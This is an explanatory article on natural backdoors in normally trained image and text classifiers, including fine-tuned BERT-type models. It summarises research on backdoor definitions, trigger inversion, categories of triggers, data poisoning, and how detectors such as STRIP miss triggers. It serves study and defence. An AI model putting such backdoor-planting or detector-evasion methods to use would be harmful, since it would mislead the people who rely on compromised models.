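# Natural backdoors in normally trained deep learning models: their categories and how common each one is

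## What a backdoor in an untampered model is

A natural backdoor is a fixed change that makes a machine-learning model give the same wrong answer for most inputs it is applied to, even though nobody has tampered with the model or its training data. The change can be a small coloured patch on a photograph or a stray word in a film review. Security researchers first studied backdoors as a form of sabotage, in which an attacker corrupts a model during training so that a secret signal later switches its output. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reported that ordinary models from reputable download sites respond to the same kind of signal without having been sabotaged. A revised version of the study, *Exploring Inherent Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (Tao, Cheng and colleagues, 2024), appeared at ACSAC, a computer security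 conference. Much of what is known about the kinds of natural backdoor and how common each one is comes from these two papers.

The models are mostly classifiers, which assign each input one label from a fixed list of classes. An image classifier takes a picture as a grid of numbers giving each pixel's brightness in red, green and blue, and returns a label such as "cat" or "stop sign". A text classifier takes a sentence or short document, and might label a film review as positive or negative. Both kinds use a long series of arithmetic operations to compute a score for each class, then return the class with the highest score.

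Training sets the numbers used in that arithmetic, called weights. The developer repeatedly runs labelled examples through the model, measures how far the scores are from the right answers, and nudges every weight in the direction that reduces the error. The usual procedure, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), reinforces any feature that helps to get the label right, whether or not a person would think it relevant. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme on planted backdoors, notes that if the cows in the training pictures always stand on grass, the model may learn to identify cows by the grass.

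### How attackers plant a backdoor

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg gave an early demonstration of a backdoor in *BadNets* (2017), prompted by concern about outsourced training. Training a large network takes weeks on many processors, so many users pay someone else to do it or start from a model that someone else has trained. The supplier can then deliver a network that matches the best networks on the customer's own test data but fails on inputs the supplier chooses. The first such network they built recognized handwritten digits.

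The usual method is data poisoning. The attacker takes a small number of training images, stamps the same little square of colour on each, changes their labels to a class of the attacker's choice, and mixes them back into the training data. A model trained on the mixture learns the ordinary task, and it also learns that the square means the chosen class. Tao and colleagues write the stamping step as

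$$\mathbf{x}' = (1-\mathbf{m})\odot\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{m}\odot\boldsymbol{\delta}$$

Here **x** is the original picture, **x′** is the stamped one, **δ** is the pattern, and **m** is a mask the same size as the picture, with values between 0 and 1. The symbol ⊙ means multiplication position by position. The original pixel stays where the mask is 0, the pattern replaces it where the mask is 1, and values in between blend the two.

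The standard example is a self-driving car whose vision system reads a stop sign as a speed limit sign whenever the sign has a certain sticker on it. Testing the system on ordinary photographs would not expose the problem, because the system reads stop signs correctly when the sticker is absent.

Text poisoning follows the same steps, with an inserted word or phrase in place of the patch. Reese and colleagues found that random words made precise triggers but were easy to notice, while common phrases went unnoticed but were also used by people who then set off the backdoor by accident. An attacker can also leave the data alone and directly alter the weights of a trained model. An injected backdoor is any backdoor that depends on tampering with the data, the training procedure or the weights.

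### The hypothesis

Tao and colleagues hypothesized that poisoning may be unnecessary because normally trained models already contain backdoors. They drew an analogy with ordinary software, where a programmer can hide a deliberate way into a program, but many exploitable flaws are just mistakes, and attackers exploit those equally well. A normally trained model is one trained on data with no poisoned samples, using a standard procedure that nobody has interfered with.

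Informally, a natural backdoor is a weakness in a normally trained model that someone can exploit by applying a fixed transformation to any input, so that people still see the original class but the model assigns a different one. The formal definition sets a numerical threshold for each part. Only the rule has to be fixed. A photographic filter, for instance, applies the same rule to every image but changes the pixels of a beach scene and a night scene quite differently.

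Nobody knows in advance what form an unplanted backdoor will take, so the study collected 20 known kinds of injected backdoor and searched clean models for triggers of the same forms.

### The vocabulary

The trigger is the transformation that activates a backdoor. It may be a patch, a filter, an inserted word or something more elaborate. The target class is the wrong answer the trigger causes the model to give.

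A universal backdoor makes a model classify inputs from every class as the target class. A label-specific backdoor does this only for inputs from one class, the victim class, for example by making the model classify cats as birds. Reese and colleagues make nearly the same distinction between "global" and "class-conditional" triggers. But when they planted a class-conditional trigger, they also added the patch to training images of other classes and kept the correct labels, so that the model would ignore the patch on every class except the victim class. Tao and colleagues don't require this of the label-specific backdoors they look for in clean models, and count any that work on the victim class, whatever their effect on other classes.

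Attack success rate (ASR) is the percentage of test inputs carrying the trigger that the model assigns to the target class. It is measured over the whole test set for a universal backdoor and over the victim class's test inputs for a label-specific one. How an ASR compares with chance depends on the number of classes, because random guessing would produce an ASR of 10% with ten equally common classes and 0.1% with a thousand.

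A trigger has to be a small change to the input, because replacing the whole picture with a photograph of something else would not show that the model has a backdoor. Three measures of the size of a change, called norms, recur throughout this research. The L0 norm is the number of input elements that changed. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The L∞ norm is the size of the largest single change.

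Which of two changes to an image counts as larger can depend on the norm. Suppose a greyscale image has 224 by 224 pixels, with brightness from 0 for black to 1 for white. Turning a black square of 22 by 22 pixels white is a change with an L0 norm of 484, an L∞ norm of 1 and an L2 norm of 22. Brightening every pixel of the original by 0.1 instead gives an L0 norm of 50,176, an L∞ norm of 0.1 and an L2 norm of 22.4. A limit on L0 can therefore allow the conspicuous square but rule out the faint brightening, while a limit on L∞ can do the reverse. Tao and colleagues sort image backdoors into four classes partly by which norm keeps the change small.

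### A patch that works on a clean model

Tao and colleagues found a universal patch backdoor in a trained copy of VGG16, an image classifier with 16 layers of weights. The copy is available from the official website of PyTorch, a widely used library for building neural networks. The patch covers 0.9% of the picture, roughly 22 by 22 pixels out of 224 by 224. When they added it to all 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the model assigned 93.82% of them (about 46,900) to a single class, although each class has only 50 validation images.

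They found the patch by trigger inversion, which other researchers had developed to detect injected backdoors. The search stamps an initial mask and pattern on a set of sample images and measures how far the model's output is from the target class. It then adjusts the mask and pattern to reduce that distance, with a penalty that grows with the size of the trigger. This is much like training, except that the weights stay fixed and the patch changes.

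Tao and colleagues also show a patch that an attacker had planted in a different ImageNet model. It covers 4.6% of the picture, about 48 by 48 pixels, which is five times the area of the natural patch. They conclude that the natural backdoor is easier to exploit than the injected one, but a single pair is weak evidence for that. An attacker chooses the patch's size and has no need to minimise it, whereas the natural patch was found by a search that penalises size. The planted patch was also trained on images of a victim class, while the natural one works across all classes. The pair does show that an unplanted trigger can be small compared with planted ones and still work on nearly every image.

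Text models can have similar backdoors. Tao and colleagues report that adding the single word "tomatoes" to a positive film review made a clean model label it negative in 90% of test samples.

Other researchers have made natural backdoors work too. *BaDExpert* (2023), a paper on filtering out inputs that carry triggers, reports an attack success rate (ASR) of 99.2% on a clean model for CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, and 99.3% on one for traffic signs. The paper attributes this to a strong correlation between a natural backdoor and the model's normal operation. The software analogy is weaker here, because a programmer can usually point to the faulty line in a program, but a network has no such line. Still, the backdoor and the model's normal operation can be partly separated. After further training of the CIFAR-10 model on deliberately mislabelled clean images, its accuracy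 fell from 94.2% to 44.8%, while the backdoor still worked 95.3% of the time.

### The models in the study

The 2024 paper covers 54 models. Twenty are ImageNet classifiers, drawn at random from the 36 normally trained ones on PyTorch's site. Another twenty are CIFAR-10 classifiers, drawn at random from 32 in two popular GitHub repositories. CIFAR-10 pictures show things like aeroplanes, cats and trucks, and are only 32 by 32 pixels. Training on them takes little compute, so the paper also uses CIFAR-10 for experiments that would have been too demanding with ImageNet.

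The remaining 14 are text classifiers, all from one public collection. Five classify IMDB film reviews as positive or negative, five do the same for Rotten Tomatoes reviews, and four sort news stories from the AG News dataset into four topics. The 2022 preprint covers 56 models because it also includes two models that analyse compiled programs.

The team found 315 natural backdoors, with at least one in every model. The sample is limited. All 40 image models are convolutional networks, which build up their answer from small local patterns. The 14 text models include fine-tuned versions of BERT and its relatives, which are small by present standards, and none is a chatbot. The team had downloaded all the models by 2022. Tao and colleagues did not audit the training data, so the claim that the models are clean rests on where they came from, which the team calls trusted sources. Reese and colleagues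 point out that nobody can check every sample in a modern training set, particularly one drawn from the internet. Poisoning is unlikely to explain the flaws in all 54 models, but it is hard to rule out for any single one.

### Who could exploit one

Tao and colleagues assume an attacker who plays no part in training but has the finished model and a small number of inputs. For most image triggers, they used 300 pictures on ImageNet models and 100 on CIFAR-10 models. For text, they used 40 film reviews or 80 news stories. Triggers that vary from picture to picture took far more images, 2,000 for ImageNet and 5,000 for CIFAR-10.

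An attacker needs the model's weights to search for a trigger this way, because the search traces how each pixel affects the model's output. Anyone can download the weights of a model posted on a public website. *Securing Code Understanding* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a study of language models for program code, also considers an attacker who can only send queries. This attacker trains a substitute to imitate the hidden model, searches the substitute for triggers, and tries them on the original. The paper adds that a user's input may happen to contain a trigger even when there is no attacker.

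A planted backdoor can be made to work only for holders of a secret key. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) describes this kind and contrasts it with the adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly so that a model gets them wrong) that arise naturally in training and that anyone can potentially exploit. Like those examples, natural backdoors have no secret key, so anyone with the model can search for a trigger.

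Tao and colleagues used "natural backdoor" in 2022 and "inherent backdoor" in 2024 for the same thing, and Chen and colleagues still use "natural" in 2026. Reese and colleagues use "natural Trojans" in their headings but prefer "natural vulnerabilities" in their analysis, because "trojan" implies that somebody meant to manipulate the model. One could object to "backdoor" for the same reason. Their preferred term is also broader, covering any brittleness or misleading feature that a clean model has learned, including those that no single trigger can exploit across many inputs.

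## The definition and its borders

Tao and colleagues set four conditions for a backdoor, whether planted or natural. The model must be accurate on ordinary inputs (functionality). The trigger must make the model predict the target class (exploitability), and the same trigger must do this for most of the victim's inputs (trigger uniformity). A person must give the altered input the same label as the original (stability of human perception). The formal version has three inequalities because one covers both exploitability and uniformity.

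All three use a loss, which measures how far an answer is from the wanted one. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the wanted class. It is 0 when that probability is 100%, about 0.1 when it is 90% and about 2.3 when it is 10%. Write f for the model, x for an input, y for its correct label, L for the loss and E for an average over inputs. Functionality then means

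$$\left|\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[L(f(x),\,y)\big]\right|\le\eta$$

where η is a small number. Without this condition, a broken model that calls everything a cat would count as having a backdoor to "cat", with no trigger needed.

The trigger is a function g that turns one input into another. For a victim class y_v and a target class y_t, exploitability and uniformity together mean

$$\left|\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_v)}\big[L(f(g(x)),\,y_t)\big]\right|\le\tau$$

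The average covers inputs from the victim class for a label-specific backdoor and from all classes for a universal one. Uniformity comes from applying the same g to every input in the average.

A small average loss guarantees a high attack success rate (ASR). If the model picks a class other than the target for an input, the target's probability is at most one half, so the loss on that input is at least ln 2, or about 0.69. If τ is 0.1, at most about 14% of inputs can fail, and the ASR is at least about 86%. But a high ASR doesn't guarantee a small average loss. A trigger with zero loss on 95% of inputs and a loss of 10 on each of the rest has an ASR of 95% and an average loss of 0.5. The definition gives no values for η and τ, and Tao and colleagues report the ASR instead in their experiments.

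The last condition uses a "human function", written f⁽ʰ⁾, an imaginary classifier that answers as a person would:

$$\left|\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[L(f^{(h)}(g(x)),\,f^{(h)}(x))\big]\right|\le\gamma$$

The definition requires a person to give the same answer before and after the change, but the trigger can be visible. People notice a small yellow patch on a photograph of a dog and still say "dog". This condition is weaker than the traditional one in research on adversarial examples, where people must not be able to see the change, so it allows much larger changes. That is one reason training a model to resist tiny changes doesn't reliably remove its backdoors.

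### How fixed is a fixed trigger?

Tao and colleagues use uniformity to separate backdoors from adversarial attacks that compute a new change for every input. But they also accept "dynamic" triggers, whose pattern and position vary from picture to picture, as long as one fixed function computes them. A program that computes a new adversarial example for each picture is also a fixed function, because a given picture always produces the same altered picture. Taken literally, the inequality therefore includes the attacks that uniformity was supposed to exclude.

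In practice, the limits on g, the function that applies the trigger, exclude attacks made separately for each picture. The search covers only two forms of trigger. The first is the stamping formula, with a mask and pattern that may depend on the picture. The second converts the picture into a set of learned features, alters them with a single layer of weights, and converts the result back into a picture. In both cases, a single set of parameters, found using a sample of pictures, has to work across the whole test set. This restricts the trigger, but how much depends on the pattern generator. A sufficiently flexible one could come close to producing a separate attack for each picture, and the definition doesn't specify how flexible is too flexible.

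The formulas also don't describe how the model acquired its weakness. Tao and colleagues use a further condition, the absence of tampering, to separate natural backdoors from injected ones.

### Replacing the human judge

The human function can't be computed, so trigger inversion would need a person to judge every sample picture after each adjustment. With 300 pictures and 1,000 adjustments, a single trigger would take 300,000 human judgements. Those judgements still wouldn't show which way to change each pixel, which the search can calculate from a model. Replacing the people with a second model wouldn't solve the problem, because that model could have natural backdoors of its own.

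Tao and colleagues therefore replace the perception condition with a distance:

$$\Phi\big(h(g(x)),\,h(x)\big)\le\beta$$

Here h converts an input into a description of it, Φ measures the distance between two descriptions, and β is the largest distance allowed. The set of possible descriptions is the regulation space. Φ must be a metric, which means that only identical descriptions are at distance zero, the distance from A to B equals the distance from B to A, and going through a third description is never shorter than going directly. The other two inequalities are unchanged. Tao and colleagues call the result the pragmatic definition.

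For a patch, the description is the picture itself, and Φ counts the pixels that differ (the L0 norm). A photographic filter changes almost every pixel, so a pixel count is useless. For filters, h can summarize the picture's style, for example by the mean and standard deviation of its pixel values, and Φ can be the L2 distance between two such summaries.

The same definition can cover triggers that no known attack uses. Tao and colleagues described a picture by its frequencies, the coarse and fine wave patterns that add up to it. They bounded the sum of the absolute changes in that description, with β set to 0.05. In 20 clean CIFAR-10 models, they found triggers of this kind with an average ASR of 89.4%. Most of the change was in the fine waves, and it looked like raindrops or ripples on water in the picture.

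Much depends on where β comes from. Tao and colleagues accept a natural trigger if it is no larger than the planted trigger of the same kind. During the search, the bound takes the form of a penalty added to the loss,

$$k\left[\frac{\Phi(h(g(x)),h(x))}{\beta}\right]^{b},\qquad b>1$$

which stays low for small changes and climbs steeply for large ones. If b were 10, a change of half the permitted size would cost about k/1000, and one of one and a half times the permitted size would cost about 58k. A large enough gain in the other part of the loss could still outweigh the penalty, so the definition's conditions have to hold again once the search has finished.

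Taking β from existing attacks makes planted and natural triggers comparable in size, but it doesn't show that people still recognize the picture, since a planted trigger's size only reflects what an attacker chose to use. Even a small distance doesn't guarantee recognition. If h keeps only the mean and standard deviation of the pixels, randomly shuffling all the pixels of a photograph gives a distance of exactly zero, although nobody could tell what the photograph had shown. The form of g makes such a trigger unlikely, but the inequality alone doesn't exclude it. A large distance also doesn't mean that people are confused. For example, faintly brightening a whole picture produces a large L0 distance, but people can still recognize the picture.

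### Half a picture

The composite trigger is the most difficult case for the pragmatic definition. In the planted version, the attacker trains the model to respond to a combination of two ordinary pictures. For example, adding an aeroplane to a picture of a car makes the model output "cat". A person would see an aeroplane and a car but no cat, so the model is clearly wrong.

Tao and colleagues look for the natural counterpart by fixing the mask at 0 for one half of the picture and 1 for the other. This leaves one half unchanged, and the search fills the other with the pattern that best produces the target class. The change covers 50% of the pixels, the same share as the planted trigger, so it always meets the numerical bound. For comparison, the planted dynamic trigger they illustrate covers 6%.

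Composite triggers worked almost every time on the CIFAR-10 models. Tao and colleagues call this unsurprising, because mixing in half of a picture from another class is very likely to change the model's prediction. The same reason makes it unclear whether these triggers should count as backdoors. In their example of a natural composite trigger, the left half resembles part of an aeroplane.

Suppose that half covers the left side of a picture of a dog. A person asked for a single label could reasonably say either "dog" or "aeroplane". If people were evenly split, the human function would give "dog" a probability of one half, and the loss in the perception condition would be about 0.69, which can't sensibly be called small. A model that answers "aeroplane" gives the same label as half of the people.

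If the half added to the dog picture looked like coloured noise, people would see only half a dog, and "aeroplane" would be a mistake. The number of changed pixels is the same whether or not the added half looks like noise, so it can't distinguish the two cases. Asking people what they see in the altered pictures would distinguish them, but Tao and colleagues judge whether a trigger is valid by its size.

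Another experiment by Tao and colleagues is consistent with this objection. They retrained a CIFAR-10 model to ignore patch triggers by showing it correctly labelled pictures that carried them. The ASR then fell below 27% for patch triggers, dynamic triggers and input-aware triggers, whose shape and colour vary with the picture, but stayed at 100% for composite triggers. Tao and colleagues suggest that the retraining removed small, low-level features on which composite triggers may not depend. It is also possible that half an aeroplane is good evidence of an aeroplane, so a model that ignored it would be a worse classifier. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations, because the retraining used small patches and did not train the model to ignore half a picture. Still, composite triggers meet the pragmatic definition by construction, and probably fail the original one whenever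 the added half is recognizable.

### Universal perturbations and adversarial patches

A universal adversarial perturbation (UAP) is a single small change that makes a clean model misclassify most inputs it is added to. It is the phenomenon most similar to a natural backdoor, because it also needs no poisoning and works across inputs. Tao and colleagues argue that a UAP differs because it has no particular target class, changes only the input itself, and has a limit on how much any one input value can change (the L∞ norm).

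The claim about targets doesn't hold for all UAPs. One of the two works that Tao and colleagues cite for their description is "Double targeted universal adversarial perturbations" (Benz et al., 2020). Suppose someone finds a small change v that makes an accurate, clean model assign most pictures to a chosen class. Then g(x) = x + v meets the exploitability condition, and it meets the bound with pixels as the regulation space and L∞ as the distance. A targeted UAP is therefore a natural backdoor under the pragmatic definition.

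In the categories of Tao and colleagues, it belongs in or very near Class III, which covers triggers with a limit on the largest pixel change. A typical Class III trigger blends a fixed pattern δ into the whole picture at a strength α, so the change is

$$x'-x=\alpha(\delta-x)$$

With pixel values between 0 and 1, blending can change no pixel by more than α. The planted attack it is modelled on uses an α of up to 0.2, which can change a pixel by a fifth of the full brightness range and is easy to see. The blended change also depends slightly on the original picture, whereas a UAP adds the same numbers to every picture. Despite these small differences, the two methods are closely related.

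Adversarial patches complicate the claim about L∞. Brown and colleagues described them in 2017 as stickers, designed by optimisation, that make an ordinary image classifier output a chosen class when they appear in a scene. They are very close to Class I triggers, which are limited in how many pixels they change. The natural patch that Tao and colleagues found in VGG16 is the same sort of object, although they searched for a mask and pattern on digital images, while Brown and colleagues wanted a sticker that would still work after being printed and moved around.

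Tao and colleagues tested whether protection against UAPs extends to natural backdoors. They used a method that can certify, for a given picture, that no UAP within a set L∞ limit will change the model's answer. It certified 66% of pictures for a model that classifies handwritten digits and 41% for a CIFAR-10 model. Against Class I triggers, it certified none for either model. This shows only that a guarantee about one norm doesn't carry over to another. The certificate would presumably fail against an adversarial patch for the same reason.

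The remaining difference between natural backdoors and universal adversarial perturbations (UAPs) or adversarial patches is scope. The definition of a natural backdoor also covers filters, warped lines and other changes that no fixed set of added numbers can produce, and Tao and colleagues say that existing work fits within their framework. The definition excludes untargeted UAPs because the exploitability condition requires a target class. Targeted UAPs and adversarial patches are best treated as kinds of natural backdoor that researchers already knew under other names. Small patches that fool clean models were therefore already known in 2022. The new contribution was to search the same models for many other forms of trigger and count the ones found.

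### Does it matter that someone searched for the trigger?

In their study of code models, Chen and colleagues distinguish natural triggers from UAPs differently. They describe a UAP as something an attacker builds by optimisation, which needn't correspond to any meaningful feature, and a natural trigger as something that comes from the training data. For example, a variable name might happen to occur mostly in programs with a certain label, so the model learns to use it as a shortcut.

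Yet they also find their natural triggers by optimisation. For a target label y, they search for the sequence of tokens (words or fragments of code) t that minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[L(f(x\oplus t),\,y)\big]$$

where ⊕ means adding the sequence to the program x. This is the quantity in the exploitability condition of Tao and colleagues, with x ⊕ t in place of g(x). It has no term for how much the trigger changes the program.

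Chen and colleagues answer that the search doesn't create a new vulnerability, and that the triggers it finds are probes for features the model has already learned. That is a fair description, but it also applies to UAPs. Searching for a UAP doesn't change the model's weights, and the weakness it exploits also arose during ordinary training. So neither the origin of the weakness nor the use of a search distinguishes natural backdoors from UAPs.

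The content of the trigger might help distinguish a learned shortcut from a targeted UAP for code. A trigger is arguably a learned shortcut if it is a name that appears in the training data mainly alongside the target label. If it is a string that nobody would ever write, it is hard to see how it differs from a targeted UAP. Making this distinction would require checking each trigger against the training data, and Chen and colleagues conclude only that biased data can be one of the causes of natural backdoors.

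The evidence from image models is mixed. Tao and colleagues compared triggers from two kinds of CIFAR-10 model. The trigger from a vision transformer, a network that processes a picture as a series of small squares, showed features of the target class. The trigger from ResNet-50, a convolutional network, consisted of random pixel patterns. On a strict reading of Chen and colleagues, only the transformer's trigger would be natural. Both qualify under the definition of Tao and colleagues, which covers any trigger that nobody planted, whatever it looks like and wherever it came from.

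### Spurious features

The learned shortcuts that Chen and colleagues describe are a kind of spurious feature, which is something that accompanies a label in the training data without being part of the object, such as grass in photos of cows. In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) looked for such features across ImageNet. They used principal component analysis, which finds the main directions in which data vary, to pick out features used by a trained network, and then visualised them.

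"Spurious Features Everywhere" found that the harmful spurious feature of a class is enough, by itself, to make a classifier predict that class. It also introduced Spurious ImageNet, a dataset for measuring how much any ImageNet classifier depends on these features. This is close to finding a backdoor trigger, but a trigger must also work when the image contains an object of another class. A model might label an empty meadow "cow" because of the grass, but grass is a trigger only if adding it to pictures of dogs by a fixed rule makes the model label most of them "cow". Grass could easily be enough to decide the label of an empty meadow but too weak to override a clearly visible dog.

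Spurious features are therefore good candidates for natural backdoors, but each one needs testing on pictures of other classes. Some natural triggers may not be spurious features in this sense. A pattern of random pixels, for example, may never have appeared in a training picture, although it may exploit a texture that accompanied a label there.

Other triggers are real features of the target class. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) mentions an earlier finding that adding antlers to CIFAR-10 pictures of other classes makes models more likely to answer "deer". Antlers are excellent evidence of a deer, and a model that ignored them would recognize deer less accurately. They become a trigger only because someone can paste them onto a horse, which most people would still recognize as a horse. However, the definition requires a trigger to work on most inputs,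 and this finding shows only that "deer" becomes a more likely answer.

Khaddaj and colleagues also found that adding a tennis ball to an ImageNet picture can make a model classify it as "tennis ball", and they call the ball a naturally occurring trigger. They have a good case under the formal definition, since a person would normally still name the dog or the car as the subject. But the model's prediction does describe something in the picture, and it counts as an error because ImageNet gives each picture a single label. This problem is more severe for the composite trigger, where the competing object takes up half the picture.

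### Natural triggers that someone still has to plant

*Natural Backdoor Datasets* (Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2022), published at NeurIPS as *Finding Naturally Occurring Physical Backdoors in Image Datasets*, uses the term "natural backdoor" differently. Wenger and colleagues wanted to study planted backdoors whose triggers are real objects, such as sunglasses. Photographing enough examples takes months, so they looked for suitable pictures in existing collections.

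If a dataset contains many pictures of tables with pencils on them, an attacker can relabel those pictures "chair" and leave the labels on the other table pictures unchanged. A model trained on this dataset learns to associate pencils with the label "chair". The pencils were already in the pictures, but the new labels created the false association. In the terms used by Tao and colleagues, this is data poisoning and the backdoor is injected.

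To find good trigger objects, Wenger and colleagues built a network in which each point is a kind of object and each line shows how many pictures contain both objects it connects. A useful trigger has strong links to many other objects. The objects it is meant to affect should have few links to each other, or the model may learn to associate the wrong ones with the target. In Open Images, a dataset that lists all the objects in each picture, they identified jeans as a candidate trigger for pictures of guitars, motorcycles, umbrellas, horses and several other objects.

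They measured how often models gave the target label to pictures containing the trigger object. The average was 68% when a fifth of the training pictures had been relabelled and 0% for clean models, trained without relabelling. The objects were therefore not natural backdoors to the target classes in the experiment, though they might have worked for some other class. These datasets should not be counted as evidence of flaws in clean models. Accuracy on ordinary pictures fell from 79% to 72% when the backdoor was present.

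They do show how ordinary a planted trigger can look. Activation Clustering, a detection method that searches a model's internal features for a separate group of poisoned pictures, identified only 9.7% of them. STRIP, which lays other pictures over an input and checks whether the model's answer stays suspiciously stable, caught 4%. When Tao and colleagues tried STRIP on universal patch triggers in 20 clean ImageNet models, it missed at least 20% of the triggered pictures in 16 of the models. They think this is because natural triggers use features the model has learned for its normal work, which get mixed up with the normal features of the overlaid pictures.

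### Can anyone tell planted from natural?

Khaddaj and colleagues argue that, without assumptions about the data or the attack, planted triggers can't be told apart from features already in the data. Many defences treat poisoned examples as outliers, using methods from a branch of statistics that deals with partly corrupted data. Those methods work because something is known about the uncorrupted data, for instance that extreme values are very rare. Nobody has a comparable description of photographs, so a planted trigger is just another pattern that helps to predict a label.

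To illustrate this, they pasted computer-generated hats onto cat pictures in the ImageNet training set without changing the labels, which were all still correct. Models trained on these pictures were then more likely to predict "cat" when a hat appeared on something else. It is unclear whether a detector should flag the cats in hats, because an honest collector who happened to find many such cats could have ended up with similar pictures. The tennis ball example shows the same problem without any change to the training data. These examples are persuasive, but they don't prove the point for every dataset and every trigger.

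Every defence must therefore assume something. Some assume that poisoned pictures form a separate group inside the model, others that the trigger is small or has a certain shape, or that poisoned examples do nothing to improve accuracy on clean ones. An attacker who knows the assumption can design a trigger that violates it. The bound β is also such an assumption. It determines in advance which of the many features a model responds to will count as triggers, and a different regulation space would give a different list.

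Khaddaj and colleagues propose an assumption of their own, that the planted trigger is the strongest feature in the training data. They measure strength by what one more example does. Let o(k) be the model's average score for the given label on pictures with a feature, when exactly k training pictures have that feature. The strength at k is

$$s(k)=o(k+1)-o(k)$$

They tested this on eight poisoned versions of CIFAR-10, training 100,000 models for each version on random subsets of the pictures. In seven versions, estimated strength ranked a poisoned picture above a clean one at least 97% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In the eighth, the figure was only 60.9%, because so many pictures were poisoned that a random half of the dataset still contained plenty, and one more made almost no difference. Training on 30% of the pictures instead of half raised the figure to 99.3%.

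Their justification for the assumption effectively excludes natural backdoors. They reason that a model trained without any poisoned pictures should not respond to the trigger, because they would regard a model that did as already compromised. In the notation above, o(0) should be low, but with a natural backdoor it is already high for the target class. Planting the same trigger would then add little, so a method that looks for large increases would find little. If the trigger never occurs in the training pictures, there are also no pictures to remove.

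The distinction between natural and injected backdoors is still meaningful. Khaddaj and colleagues ask what someone can infer from the data, while Tao and colleagues define the difference by what people did to it. Two datasets of cats in hats could be identical in every pixel even though an attacker pasted the hats into one and the cats in the other actually wore them. A model trained on the attacker's dataset would have an injected backdoor, while a model trained on the other would have a natural one. Telling the datasets apart would require a reliable account of where the pictures came from.

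## How the categories are drawn

Tao and colleagues guided their search with 20 kinds of injected backdoor, 11 for images and nine for text. They grouped these by how each one limits its change to the input. Each group has its own combination of regulation space, such as pixels or a set of learned features, and metric, usually an L0, L2 or L∞ norm.

Tao and colleagues chose these two criteria because together they determine which changes are allowed. For example, if a trigger works within an L2 limit on learned features, then a small, consistent shift in some of those features is enough to change the model's answer. According to the 2022 preprint, they also hoped that one method would find and remove all the backdoors in a group, because a separate scanner for every known attack would take too many resources to build and run. Retraining has only partly achieved this, since it mostly removed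 the other Class I triggers but not composite triggers.

| Category | Regulation space and metric | Injected attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Class I | Pixels, L0 | Patch (a fixed patch); dynamic (a patch whose pattern and position vary); input-aware (shape varies too); composite (half of another picture) |
| Class II | Pixels, L2 | WaNet (a slight warp that bends lines); invisible (a hidden string that looks like faint noise) |
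| Class III | Pixels, L∞ | Blend (a faint cartoon or random pattern over the picture); reflection (a second picture, as if reflected in glass); SIG (faint stripes) |
| Class IV | Features, L2 | Filter (an Instagram filter); DFST (a style, such as the light at sunrise) |
| Character | Characters, L0 | Encoding (lookalike or invisible characters) |
| Token/word | Words, L0 | Weight poisoning (odd words such as "cf"); TrojanLM (trigger words in a generated sentence that suits the context); InsertSent (a fixed sentence); SOS (a fixed sentence that should work only when complete) |
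| Syntactic | Sentence structure, L0 | BadNL and LWS (synonyms) |
| Syntactic | Sentence structure, other measures | HiddenKiller (a paraphrase with a set sentence pattern); style transfer (a paraphrase in a set style) |

BadNL also has an invisible-character version, which belongs with the encoding attacks. The table does not sort attacks by how the attacker plants the trigger. Tao and colleagues mention three more image attacks that poison the model in different ways, but all three use a patch or something like one, so they would belong in Class I.

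### What each metric allows

The changes below are to one colour channel of a picture with 224 by 224 pixels, with values from 0 to 1.

| Change | Share of pixels changed (L0) | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 22 by 22 patch, each pixel changed by 0.5 | 1.0% | 11 | 0.5 |
| A 10 by 10 patch, each pixel changed by 0.5 | 0.2% | 5 | 0.5 |
| Every pixel changed by 8/255 | 100% | 7.0 | 0.03 |
| Every pixel changed by 0.2 | 100% | 44.8 | 0.2 |

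The larger patch affects only 1% of the pixels, but it has a larger L2 size than the faint change to the whole picture. Suppose the limits are 6% of the pixels for L0, 8 for L2 and 0.2 for L∞. The L0 limit then allows only the two patches, the L∞ limit allows only the two changes to the whole picture, and the L2 limit allows the small patch and the faint change.

The small patch therefore meets the limits for both Class I and Class II. The classes group attacks and the searches modelled on them, but a single trigger can belong to more than one class. If searches under L0 and L2 each find a backdoor in the same model, they may have found the same weakness.

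Warping shows why some attacks suit one metric better than another. If a picture 224 pixels high has a sharp vertical edge between black and white running its full height, a warp that moves the edge sideways by one pixel changes 224 pixels by the full brightness range. Most people wouldn't notice the change, but its L∞ size is 1, the largest possible, and its L2 size is about 15. A limit on L∞ strict enough to keep a blended pattern faint would rule out this warp, so it makes sense to put WaNet under L2.

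Tao and colleagues measure a filter's effect by feeding the original and filtered pictures to an encoder, a network that converts a picture into a list of learned features, and taking the mean squared difference between the two lists. This measure is not strictly a metric because it can violate the triangle inequality, but that makes no practical difference, since limiting it is equivalent to limiting the L2 distance.

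### The search, step by step

The search needs a formula for the trigger with numbers that it can adjust. Tao and colleagues use two such templates for images. The first extends the stamping formula for a patch:

$$g_\theta(\mathbf{x})=\big(1-\mathbf{m}_{\theta_1}(\mathbf{x})\big)\odot\mathbf{x}+\mathbf{m}_{\theta_1}(\mathbf{x})\odot\boldsymbol{\delta}_{\theta_2}(\mathbf{x})$$

Here θ is the full set of parameters, θ₁ those that set the mask **m**, and θ₂ those that set the pattern **δ**. Both the mask and the pattern can now depend on the picture **x**, though for an ordinary patch they are constant. For a dynamic trigger, one small network sets the position and another sets the pattern. The blend attack uses the same mask value α at every pixel, and SIG uses a striped mask.

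The second template makes the change through learned features:

$$g_\theta(\mathbf{x})=\mathrm{Decoder}\big(\mathrm{conv}_\theta(\mathrm{Encoder}(\mathbf{x}))\big)$$

A convolutional layer sits between the encoder and the decoder, which turns features back into a picture. The layer applies the same small set of weights at every position, which suits overall changes of colour or texture. The search adjusts only these weights. The encoder and decoder can be trained on a common dataset such as ImageNet, even if the model under test was trained on something else. Tao and colleagues found that one layer was enough for the attacks they studied.

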